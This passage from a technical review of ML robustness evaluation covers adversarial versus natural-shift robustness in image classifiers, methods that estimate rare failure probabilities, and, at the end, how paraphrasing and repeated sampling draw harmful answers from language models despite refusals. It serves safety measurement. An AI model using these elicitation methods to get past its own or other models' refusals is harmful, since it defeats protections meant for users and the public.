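Attack results were far more informative about video. Each clip in the ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust collections has a central frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person. A model fails the clip if it mislabels any of these frames. Taori and colleagues found that average accuracy under PGD correlated with effective robustness at 0.84 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on the first and 4.9 on the second.

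The likely reason is that both tests measure the worst case among small changes. The differences between neighbouring frames are real, but the score depends on the worst frame, much as robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the budget. A user who classifies single frames would want to know what share of them the model gets wrong, but this test counts a clip with one misclassified frame the same as a clip with twenty. When Taori and colleagues scored only the central frames, the correlations with PGD accuracy fell to 0.30 and 0.36.

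The gains in effective robustness also did not make up for the loss of ordinary accuracy. Among the ResNet-50 models, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust, but average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively. The standard network was usually more accurate even on the worst frame.

Resistance to fog and low contrast correlated negatively with effective robustness on the worst frames, with coefficients between −0.50 and −0.64. This fits the training experiments, in which adversarial training did the most harm in fog and low contrast. A composite "robustness" score would average these opposing effects and could hide both.

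Adversarial training brought some gains in accuracy itself on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model with extra layers for removing noise had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7. Drawings lack much of the texture of photographs, so a model that depends less on fine detail may have an advantage, though the extra layers may also have contributed. Across all models without standard training, the correlation between attack results and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.30.

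### Photographs selected by one model's errors

ImageNet-A is an adversarial test made of real photographs, selected from a large number of labelled pictures because a particular ResNet-50 mislabelled them. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the results at that network's ordinary accuracy. Models below that accuracy scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is what guessing among 200 classes would give. Among models above it, each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Someone who looked only at the ImageNet-A scores might conclude that newer models had suddenly become more robust.

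Selection alone can produce such a gap. In an invented example, two models each mislabel 20,000 of 100,000 photographs, including 10,000 that both get wrong. If a researcher builds a test set from only the photographs the first model mislabels, the first model scores 0% on it and the second scores 50%, although both have an error rate of 20% on the full set. Filtering with the second model would reverse the scores.

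The filtered set also omits the photographs that the ResNet-50 labelled correctly, so nobody can use it to calculate any model's error rate on the original downloads. After allowing for the bend, Taori and colleagues saw no correlation between effective robustness on ImageNet-A and robustness to either corruptions or attacks. They point to a similar episode with Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning in text that was also filtered against existing models. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model scored 86%.

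### Limits of the comparison

The correlation of −0.05 is weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied, ranging from −1.35 to +2.09 points across the models for which Taori and colleagues list it. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, though some of this error cancels in comparisons between models because all the models were tested on the same photographs. With so little variation, chance differences could hide a modest relationship.

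According to the model list, only 13 of the 204 networks were trained against an attacker in the strict sense. Their ordinary accuracies were between 44% and 68%, well below the 76% of a standard ResNet-50, so the survey contains almost no information about robust models with high ordinary accuracy. Bunzel's comparison showed that such models now exist. Taori and colleagues also ran the attacks on only a tenth of the test pictures for most models.

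A more basic limitation is that the surveys compared models with one another. If the correlation had been 0.9, an engineer could have used attack results to rank several models, but would still have needed measured error rates to convert a model's robust accuracy into an expected number of mistakes. A correlation across models also does not show which photographs a given model will get wrong, or whether those photographs are the ones with an adversarial error nearby.

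### Whether adversarial robustness survives a shift

People sometimes confuse this comparison with the question of whether a model that withstands attacks on its original test pictures also withstands them on pictures from elsewhere. A tester answers that question by running the attack on the shifted pictures too and comparing robust accuracy on the two sets. The result matters to someone who expects an attacker, but it is not an error rate in ordinary use, because both measurements include an attack.

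Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models, of which they had trained more than 500 themselves. They used 23 shifts in the data, including ImageNetV2, drawings and the standard corruptions, and 6 kinds of attack that the models had not trained against. They report that robustness fell by an average of 18, 31 and 24 percentage points for their three groups of models. These figures appear to combine the two kinds of test in equal parts:

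| Models trained for | Fall on shifted pictures | Fall under unfamiliar attacks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 points | 42 points | 31 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 points | 22 points | 24 points |

The large fall for the $\ell_2$ models therefore comes mainly from new attacks rather than new pictures. Li and colleagues also found that the most robust models lost the most percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.8% to 44.5% on shifted pictures, and the weakest adversarially trained model they list fell from 43.3% to 25.4%. However, the best model lost a slightly smaller share of its original score (37% against 41%).

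Some failures are much more severe than the average. One model's robust accuracy fell by 46 points when the images had Gaussian noise, while the average fall was 9 points.

Under most shifts, robust accuracy on the original pictures predicts robust accuracy on the shifted ones. For the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ models and natural shifts, the fitted line has a slope of 0.64 and an $R^2$ of 0.99. Li and colleagues extended such lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original pictures, and obtained limits of 66%, 71% and 43% on shifted pictures for the three groups. This assumes the lines continue well beyond existing models. In the conference version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), they report verifying the prediction that existing methods are unlikely to do much better.

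They also compared robust accuracy on the original pictures with ordinary accuracy on the shifted ones, which is directly relevant to errors made without an attacker. They found no evident correlation for CIFAR-10 and a weak one for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, had earlier reported a positive correlation for a smaller collection of CIFAR-10 models. In that collection, models with higher robust accuracy often had higher ordinary accuracy too, so the two results may differ because of the confounding by ordinary accuracy that effective robustness was meant to remove. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment, because its attacks and corruptions may not represent all realistic threats.

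### Predicting accuracy from ordinary accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is a much better predictor of accuracy under many natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted their accuracy on original and shifted data after transforming both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse normal function used earlier for flat boundaries. Straight lines fitted many of the results closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing the network, the amount of training data or the training time moved a model along the line but hardly ever away from it.

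Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which such a line appears. There are two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$, and the inputs of each class have a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the centre $y\mu$. A linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 then has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Suppose the shift moves the centre to $\alpha\mu+c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. The new accuracy satisfies

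$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$

The first term is a straight line, and the second is small because a random direction in $n$ dimensions typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt n$ along $\theta$. For example, with 3,072 dimensions, $\alpha/\gamma=0.8$ and $c/(\gamma\sigma)=2$, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy would typically score between 90% and 91% on the shifted data. But an adversary who knew the model could choose $\Delta=-\theta$ and reduce the accuracy to 25%. In this model, accuracy under the worst shift of a given size is therefore a very poor guide to accuracy under a typical one, for much the same reason that accuracy under attack is a poor guide to accuracy under random noise of the same length.

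The linear trend does not hold for some shifts. In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in tissue images, and the new images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on the new one. For photographs from new camera traps, the $R^2$ of the linear fit was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.54 for those trained from scratch.

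Gaussian noise is another exception. On CIFAR-10 pictures with independent noise in each pixel, the $R^2$ was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues matched the noise's correlations between pixels to those of the pictures, the $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the error rate under independent noise, even on a familiar dataset.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also be less accurate under distribution shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the original hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. The differences in accuracy on the original hospitals were small,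 but the pattern was clear in a second set of classifiers, which were trained to rely on different features from one another and covered a wider range. Four of five further datasets showed inverse correlations to some extent.

This happens when a model can use a spurious feature, such as the water behind most ducks, that helps on the original data and misleads on the new data. An engineer who always keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the original data will then discard the versions that would have made fewer errors in use.

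The inverse correlation disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one graph. The result looked like a vertical line, as in an earlier large study that had reported no inverse correlations. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in general, including the one by Taori and colleagues, because a relationship across different networks may be absent or reversed among versions of a single network.

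### Estimates without labels

Fitting the line for a new setting requires labelled images from that setting, and an engineer who has those could test the model on them directly. Methods that need only unlabelled images are more useful in practice.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) measure how often two models give the same label to a picture, which can be done without knowing the correct label. They found that when models' accuracies in a new setting follow a line against their ordinary accuracies, the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows a line with almost the same slope and intercept. An engineer can fit the agreement line on unlabelled pictures and use it to estimate a model's accuracy in the new setting from its ordinary accuracy. The method needs several models, and it has no good justification where the accuracies do not follow a line. Agreement can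 also mislead if the models share a mistake. If every network has learned to recognise ducks from the water around them, the networks will agree on the wrong label for a duck on grass.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's error rate on new, unlabelled pictures without needing other models. The method uses labelled pictures from the original setting to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of predictions below it equals the model's error rate. The estimated error rate on the new pictures is the share of predictions that fall below the same threshold. For example, if a model errs on 10% of the original pictures and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of the new pictures, the estimated error rate is 25%.

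The estimate is too low if the shift makes the model wrong but leaves it confident. Garg and colleagues argue that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about the shift, since the same new pictures could have different correct labels. Adversarially trained models also tend to have unusual confidence scores. Croce and colleagues found that most of their $\ell_\infty$-robust models were underconfident, with a gap between confidence and accuracy that averaged 21%, compared with 4% for a standard model. Fitting a separate threshold for each model corrects for this on the original pictures, but the correction may not hold on new ones.

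### Models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the same natural test sets, but not always the same measures. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) tests vision transformers on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. It defines effective robustness as accuracy on the new pictures divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes that this conflicts with the earlier definition. The two definitions can rank models differently. On the invented trend above, standard models with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90% score 69% and 80% on new pictures. Both have an effective robustness of zero by Taori and colleagues' definition, but their ratios are 0.86 and 0.89.

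In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 more recent vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success fell by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The lowest rate, 10.3%, was for a version of DINOv2 trained on carefully selected images. Models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. This agrees with the 2020 finding that more data helps only sometimes.

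But the "attacks" in that study are random changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and the drawings of ImageNet-R. None of them is a gradient-guided search within a norm budget. Zimmerli and colleagues had no unaltered originals for ImageNet-R, so they estimated attack success from the relative loss of accuracy compared with ordinary photographs. This number measures the effect of a natural distribution shift, and treating it as the result of an adversarial search would wrongly suggest that adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shift are correlated. The study therefore cannot confirm or refute the correlation of −0.05 for current models.

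Model size seems to matter less when several shifts occur at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports 100,000 experiments. Models performed worse under combined shifts than under single ones, and misleading correlations, such as between animals and backgrounds, reduced performance more than unfamiliar kinds of picture did. Pretraining on other data and adding simple variations to the training pictures both helped, while more complex models brought limited benefits. The researchers weighted every condition equally in the test data, so their averages, like ImageNet-C scores, are not deployment error rates.

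## Estimating small failure probabilities by sampling

The surveys measured error rates of several per cent or more, for which a few thousand test pictures are enough. An engineer may instead need to know whether a model fails on one noisy picture in a thousand or one in a billion, and an attack result cannot show which. If the engineer can specify a distribution of perturbations, the failure rate is an ordinary probability, but it is hard to estimate without running the model billions of times. Some methods for this start from errors that an attack has found.

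### Plain random sampling

The noise tests described so far all used plain Monte Carlo, which counts the errors among $n$ random draws and divides by $n$. If the true error rate is $\mu$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$. For rare failures, the useful figure is the relative error, which is this standard deviation divided by $\mu$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}.$$

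The expected number of errors is $n\mu$, and it must be about 100 for the estimate to fall within 10% of the truth about two times in three. At an error rate of one in a million, that requires 100 million draws. For 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation gives about 380 million draws. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition based on Markov's inequality, which avoids the approximation but would require 2 billion draws.

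Showing that an error rate $\mu$ lies below some limit takes fewer trials than estimating it precisely. The chance of drawing $n$ changes without an error is $(1-\mu)^n\approx e^{-n\mu}$, which falls to 5% when $n\mu=\ln 20\approx3$. If a tester sees no errors in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on $\mu$ is therefore about $3/n$. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without an error, or about 4.7 million if the test is planned to tolerate one error.

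A model can meet the requirement and still fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 2 million, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without an error. For a 95% chance, its rate would have to be about one in 58 million.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 draws per picture in PRBench, so a picture with no errors in those draws could still have an error rate of 3%.

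### Drawing more of the dangerous changes

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by taking them from a different distribution, one that produces errors more often, and correcting for the difference. Let $p(\delta)$ be the density of the perturbation distribution and $q(\delta)$ the density of the one the tester actually draws from. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x+\delta_i\in E]\,\frac{p(\delta_i)}{q(\delta_i)},\qquad \delta_i\sim q,$$

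where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If $q$ produces a certain change 1,000 times as often as $p$ does, an error there counts as a thousandth of an error. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that can produce every error that $p$ can, but its spread depends heavily on the choice of $q$.

An attack can help the tester choose where to sample. Suppose the error set has a flat boundary at a distance of $4.75\sigma$ from the picture, which makes the error rate in Gaussian noise one in a million. PGD finds the nearest error, and the tester centres the noise on that error instead of on the clean picture. Half of the draws then cause errors. An error right on the boundary has a weight of $e^{-4.75^2/2}$, or about 1 in 80,000, and errors further in have smaller weights. The weighted average is one in a million, and estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about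 540 draws, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

In this example the attack succeeds, half of the shifted draws cause errors, and the error rate is one in a million. The perturbation distribution enters the calculation only through the weights. Weighting cannot convert an attack success rate into an error rate in the same way, because PGD searches for its perturbation instead of drawing it from a distribution with a known density $q$.

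Importance sampling is also less sensitive to a mediocre attack than the half-space formula. If PGD returns an error in the same direction as the nearest one but 20% further away, the formula gives about 6 errors in a billion. Importance sampling centred on the same point still gives one in a million on average, but needs about 810 draws instead of 540. It also does not require a flat boundary, because the tester runs the model on every draw.

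Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, built an estimator of this kind and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared it with methods including the first-order reliability method (FORM), which is structural engineers' name for the half-space formula. They acknowledge that their estimator depends on how effective the attacks are and cannot handle images as large as ImageNet's. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, apply the same correction to complex autonomous systems, using a learned adversary instead of PGD.

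### Missing a failure region

Suppose PGD has missed a second flat boundary, $4.5\sigma$ from the picture on the opposite side. The errors behind it add 3.4 in a million, so the true error rate is 4.4 in a million. Noise centred on the first error would reach the second region about once in $10^{20}$ draws. The tester will report one in a million with an apparent relative error of 10%, with no sign of the mistake in the sample. The estimate is still mathematically right on average, but only because draws that reach the second region, which are too rare to see in practice, have weights above $10^{14}$.

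Bai and colleagues' 2020 method rules this out by finding every region that matters before sampling begins. It works for Gaussian noise and for models whose output is piecewise linear in the input, such as random forests and networks of ReLUs (units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged). An exact optimisation program first finds the most probable error, called the first dominating point. For independent noise, this is the error nearest to the picture. The program then makes a flat cut through that point, at right angles to the line from the picture, and discards everything beyond the cut. It finds the most probable error in what is left, cuts there too, and repeats this until it can prove that no errors remain.

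Every error then lies beyond at least one cut. The tester samples from a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each dominating point, so no error can have an enormous weight. Bai and colleagues prove that, unlike with plain sampling, the number of draws needed for a given relative error does not grow exponentially as the failure threshold rises. In the example with two boundaries, the program would find the error at $4.5\sigma$ first and the one at $4.75\sigma$ second.

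Finding all the dominating points requires solving a series of integer programs, which can take very long for a large network. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the same four researchers later argued that testers often don't need the full list. When a region is missed, the relative error becomes huge only because it includes draws that will almost certainly never occur. If the missed region is $6\sigma$ away, it contributes one error in a billion, and leaving it out of an estimate of one in a million changes the result by 0.1%. They prove that sampling around only the most significant dominating points gives a close estimate with high probability, as long as the number of draws stays moderate. They present this as a complement to the older criteria and warn that it risks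 underestimation.

That risk could be considerable for an image classifier. The theorem applies in the limit of ever rarer failures, where the nearest region accounts for almost all of the failure probability. At a fixed failure rate, many regions slightly further away can together contribute more than the nearest one. If the nearest boundary is at $4.75\sigma$ and another 100 lie at $5\sigma$ in directions at right angles to one another, the nearest contributes about one error in a million and the other 100 together add 29. A tester who sampled only around the nearest error would then underestimate the rate by a factor of about 30.

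Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, add a discovery stage that looks for failures in several regions before estimation starts. They designed it for engineering models that provide no gradients. A search like this makes a tester less likely to overlook a failure region, but unlike the integer programs, it cannot prove that none is left.

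### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires knowing roughly where the errors are. Multilevel splitting instead moves towards them in stages. Kahn and Harris introduced it in 1951 to study the transmission of particles, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

They give each altered picture a score that measures how close the model is to an error. If $z_i(x)$ is the model's output for label $i$ and $c$ is the original label, the score is

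$$s(x)=\max_{i\neq c}\big(z_i(x)-z_c(x)\big).$$

The score is negative while the original label leads, and reaches zero when another label catches up. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Draw $N$ random changes from the perturbation distribution and calculate the score of each altered picture.
2. Set a level $L_1$ that only the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ pictures again.
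4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level. The acceptance rule keeps the pictures distributed as the original noise would be if it produced only scores above $L_1$.
5. Set a higher level from the new scores and repeat, until the level reaches zero.

The error rate is the product of the shares that survived at each level:

$$\mu=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big),\qquad L_0=-\infty,\;L_K=0.$$

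If a tester uses 1,000 pictures per level and a tenth survive at each of six levels, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Ideally, the pictures at every level are independent, and each share then has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$. The squared relative errors of independent factors approximately add, so the relative error of the product is $\sqrt{6\times0.009}\approx23\%$. The same number of plain draws, 6,000, would have a 0.6% chance of producing at least one failure.

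That comparison leaves out the random steps, each of which requires a run of the model. With 1,000 steps per picture, the setting Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment, the six levels take about 5 million runs. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same relative error of 23%, which is less than four times as many. The advantage of splitting grows quickly for rarer failures. For a failure probability of one in a trillion, splitting needs 12 levels and about 11 million runs to reach a relative error of 33%, while plain sampling would need about 9 trillion runs.

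If a model never errs, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report an error rate of zero. This zero is a statistical judgement and does not prove that the model never errs.

### Tests of the splitting method

Webb and colleagues first used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It is small enough for exact verification, and other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per level, found violations of all 172 and gave a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no violation for 8 of the 172. By the $3/n$ rule, each of those eight probably has a failure probability below 3 in 10 billion. A typical splitting run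 took about 3 seconds, and a plain sampling run took about 3 minutes.

For larger inputs, they estimated how often uniform noise changes the label of an MNIST or CIFAR-10 picture. Splitting agreed closely with plain sampling where errors were common enough to measure with 5 billion plain draws. On MNIST, 250 random steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, but CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values, needed more steps. The two methods also agreed on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, where splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and 5 million plain draws took about an hour.

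These checks all cover either failures that plain sampling can measure or, in the collision example, a network with only six inputs. They are weaker evidence that an estimate of $10^{-15}$ is accurate in a space of thousands of dimensions, where nobody has an independent figure to compare it with.

Another of their experiments shows how far robustness within a budget carried over to random noise. They trained an MNIST network with a method that makes it provably robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1, and measured its error rate in uniform noise during training. With noise of up to 0.1, the network rarely erred even before robust training began. With noise of up to 0.2, the error rate fell as training went on. With noise of up to 0.3, it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The certificates for 0.1 alone would have shown steady progress even while the model was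 getting worse in noise of up to 0.3.

The certification method ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so only splitting could detect this. At 0.1, the two methods together bound the share of pictures that have no errors within the budget. The share with a certificate is a lower bound, and the share for which splitting reports zero is an estimated upper bound.

Webb and colleagues accept that their measure is less suitable when there is a real adversary, who may find an error in a region so small that its probability is below the stopping threshold or exactly zero.

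### Estimators that use gradients

The random steps are the slow part of splitting, since few directions in a high-dimensional space lead toward an error. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) guides them with the model's gradients, which PGD also uses. Gradient-guided moves need a smooth target, so the method replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. Each altered picture gets the weight $e^{-\beta V}$, where $V$ is the amount by which its score falls short of an error. At $\beta=0$ the weighted distribution is the original noise, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the errors. The estimate is again a product, this time of the average factors by which the weights change from one value of $\beta$ to the next. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) had used a similar chain of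 distributions with gradient-based moves.

The gradients bias the search, as they do in an attack, but an acceptance rule corrects for this at every move, so the result is still an estimate of a probability under the original noise.

Tit and colleagues compared their gradient-guided estimator with Webb and colleagues' older one on a linear model with a known error rate. Counting each gradient as two runs of the model, they found that theirs had only a small advantage at an error rate of one in a million but a clear one at one in a trillion. On an MNIST digit with uniform noise of up to 0.15, their reference value for the error rate was $2.7\times10^{-16}$. The older estimator needed at least 500 random steps per level to approach this value, and gave much lower figures with fewer. The gradient-guided estimator needed about 10 steps per level.

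They also tested one ImageNet picture on each of two networks:

| Network | Noise limit | Reference error rate | Result of the older splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.13 | $3.2\times10^{-11}$ | Too low, and zero in one setting |
| ResNet-18 | 0.01 | $1.1\times10^{-8}$ | Zero, even with many samples and steps |

These zeros are a serious fault for safety work, because a tester without the reference value would take them as a sign of extreme reliability. Tit and colleagues explain that estimates of rare-event probabilities tend to be too low in most runs and far too high in a few, so they are right only when averaged over endless repetitions. A tester usually does one run, so the estimate will probably be too low.

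The reference values come from long runs of the gradient-guided method, since no exact answer was available. If that method had missed a failure region, the reference values would be too low as well. Plain sampling could check the ResNet-18 figure to within about 10% with 9 billion draws, but the MNIST figure of $2.7\times10^{-16}$ is too small to check this way. The theorem guarantees only that the estimate converges to the right value as the number of samples grows without limit, and it gives no margin of error for a particular run.

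On the ResNet-18 picture, noise of up to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, caused an error about once in 90 million draws. Rusak and colleagues' attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, however, usually succeeded even when limited to changes a tenth that size.

### Limits with a guarantee

Sometimes an engineer needs assurance that the error rate is below a limit more than an estimate of the rate. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a procedure that keeps testing until it has enough evidence to establish a stated limit with a stated confidence. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can certify networks that are too large for exact verification. But it relies on plain random sampling, so the number of tests grows roughly in inverse proportion to the limit. Guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million takes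 millions of tests, as the $3/n$ rule implies.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, also test whether the failure probability at a picture is below a critical level, but they use a form of splitting. Unlike their later gradient-guided estimator, this test has guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

*PROVEN* (2018) avoids sampling. It builds on certification methods that enclose a network's output between two linear functions of the input. Those methods calculate the worst value a linear function can take when every input value changes in the worst direction at once. PROVEN instead calculates how likely such a bad value is when the changes are random.

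The difference is easy to see in a linear model with equal weights $w$ on 784 input values. If each value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst total change is $784w\varepsilon$. If the changes are independent and uniform, the total has a standard deviation of about $16w\varepsilon$ and stays below $60w\varepsilon$ with a probability of 99.99%. A tester who accepts one failure in 10,000 could therefore certify a budget 13 times as large. The gain should be smaller for a neural network, because the enclosing functions become looser as the budget grows, but PROVEN still certified larger budgets at 99.99% than the worst-case methods did. The bound holds with certainty for the stated noise, but the advantage in this example depends on the changes being independent and disappears if all the values rise and fall together.

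Newer methods calculate a range that is certain to contain the failure probability. They divide the possible inputs into pieces and use verification to show that the model is right everywhere in some pieces and wrong everywhere in others. Suppose the proven safe pieces hold 99.2% of the probability, the proven unsafe ones 0.3%, and the undecided ones 0.5%. The failure probability is then between 0.3% and 0.8%, and dividing the undecided pieces further will narrow the range. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) and *BaB-prob* (2025) use this strategy. BaB-prob divides the inputs according to whether the signal entering a particular unit of the network is positive or negative.

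*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space using regression trees fitted to samples drawn close to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then refines the pieces in order of their probability. The samples affect only how quickly the range for the failure probability narrows, so an unlucky draw cannot make the guarantee false.

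A method can establish a failure rate of one in a million only if the pieces it leaves undecided together hold less than a millionth of the probability. This is hard for photographs. Halving the range of each of 3,072 input values once would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces, far too many to check, so a method has to be very selective about where it cuts.

### From one picture to many, under a stated distribution

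Most of these methods estimate the error rate around a single picture. Tit and colleagues point out that the average over many pictures is often much easier to measure, because a few pictures with high error rates account for most of it. If 9,900 pictures each have an error rate of one in a billion and another 100 each have a rate of 20%, the average is 0.2%. Plain sampling over randomly chosen pictures would measure this to within 10% in about 50,000 draws. An engineer who wants the overall error rate in noise may therefore not need rare-event estimation, and would be badly misled by using a precise estimate of $10^{-9}$ for one of the low-error pictures instead.

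The calculation, for one picture or for many, starts from a specified perturbation distribution. Webb and colleagues list it as one of the three things their method needs, along with the network and the score. Small changes to the distribution can affect the estimate far more than sampling error does. When Tit and colleagues raised the limit of the uniform noise in their MNIST test from 0.15 to 0.18, the reference error rate rose from $2.7\times10^{-16}$ to $1.7\times10^{-7}$, a factor of about 600 million.

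With importance sampling, a tester who has stored the draws and the model's answers can check how the error rate depends on $p$ without running the model again. The tester replaces $p$ in the weights with another density and recalculates the rate, which works if the draws cover the errors that matter under the new density. For the flat boundary at $4.75\sigma$, a camera with 20% more noise than the tester assumed would have an error rate of 37 in a million instead of one in a million. A proof that the rate is below two in a million at the assumed noise level would not apply to that camera.

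## Language models and the step from elicited failures to deployment rates

Testers cannot set a perturbation budget for a language model's prompts as they can for images, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a request, whereas a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the request.

Paraphrasing a question can also greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and had another language model reword each one 25 times, using ordinary paraphrases rather than attacks. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was about one in 8 million,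 but for one paraphrase of that question it was 28%.

Outputs can also vary when the prompt stays the same. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 StrongREJECT questions. They first took only the most likely token at each step, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per question. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

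| Model | Single likeliest answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A question counts in the last column if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so these figures still measure whether failures exist, not how common they are. Rare failures matter when a model is widely used. If people send a model a billion prompts a day and it fails on one in a million, it fails 1,000 times a day.

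The deployment error rate is still a weighted average over the inputs, but a language model may fail on a given prompt only some of the time. Each prompt $x$ therefore contributes its share of use, $w(x)$, multiplied by the probability $p(x)$ that the model fails on it. A successful attack produces a prompt with a large $p(x)$, which proves that the model can fail. That prompt's $w(x)$ may be practically zero if nobody else would ever type it, but it may rise quickly if the attacker publishes the prompt.

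### The failure probability of one prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability $p(x)$ as the chance that a randomly drawn answer to prompt $x$ shows the behaviour in question. When this probability is small, plain sampling requires many samples, as it does with images.

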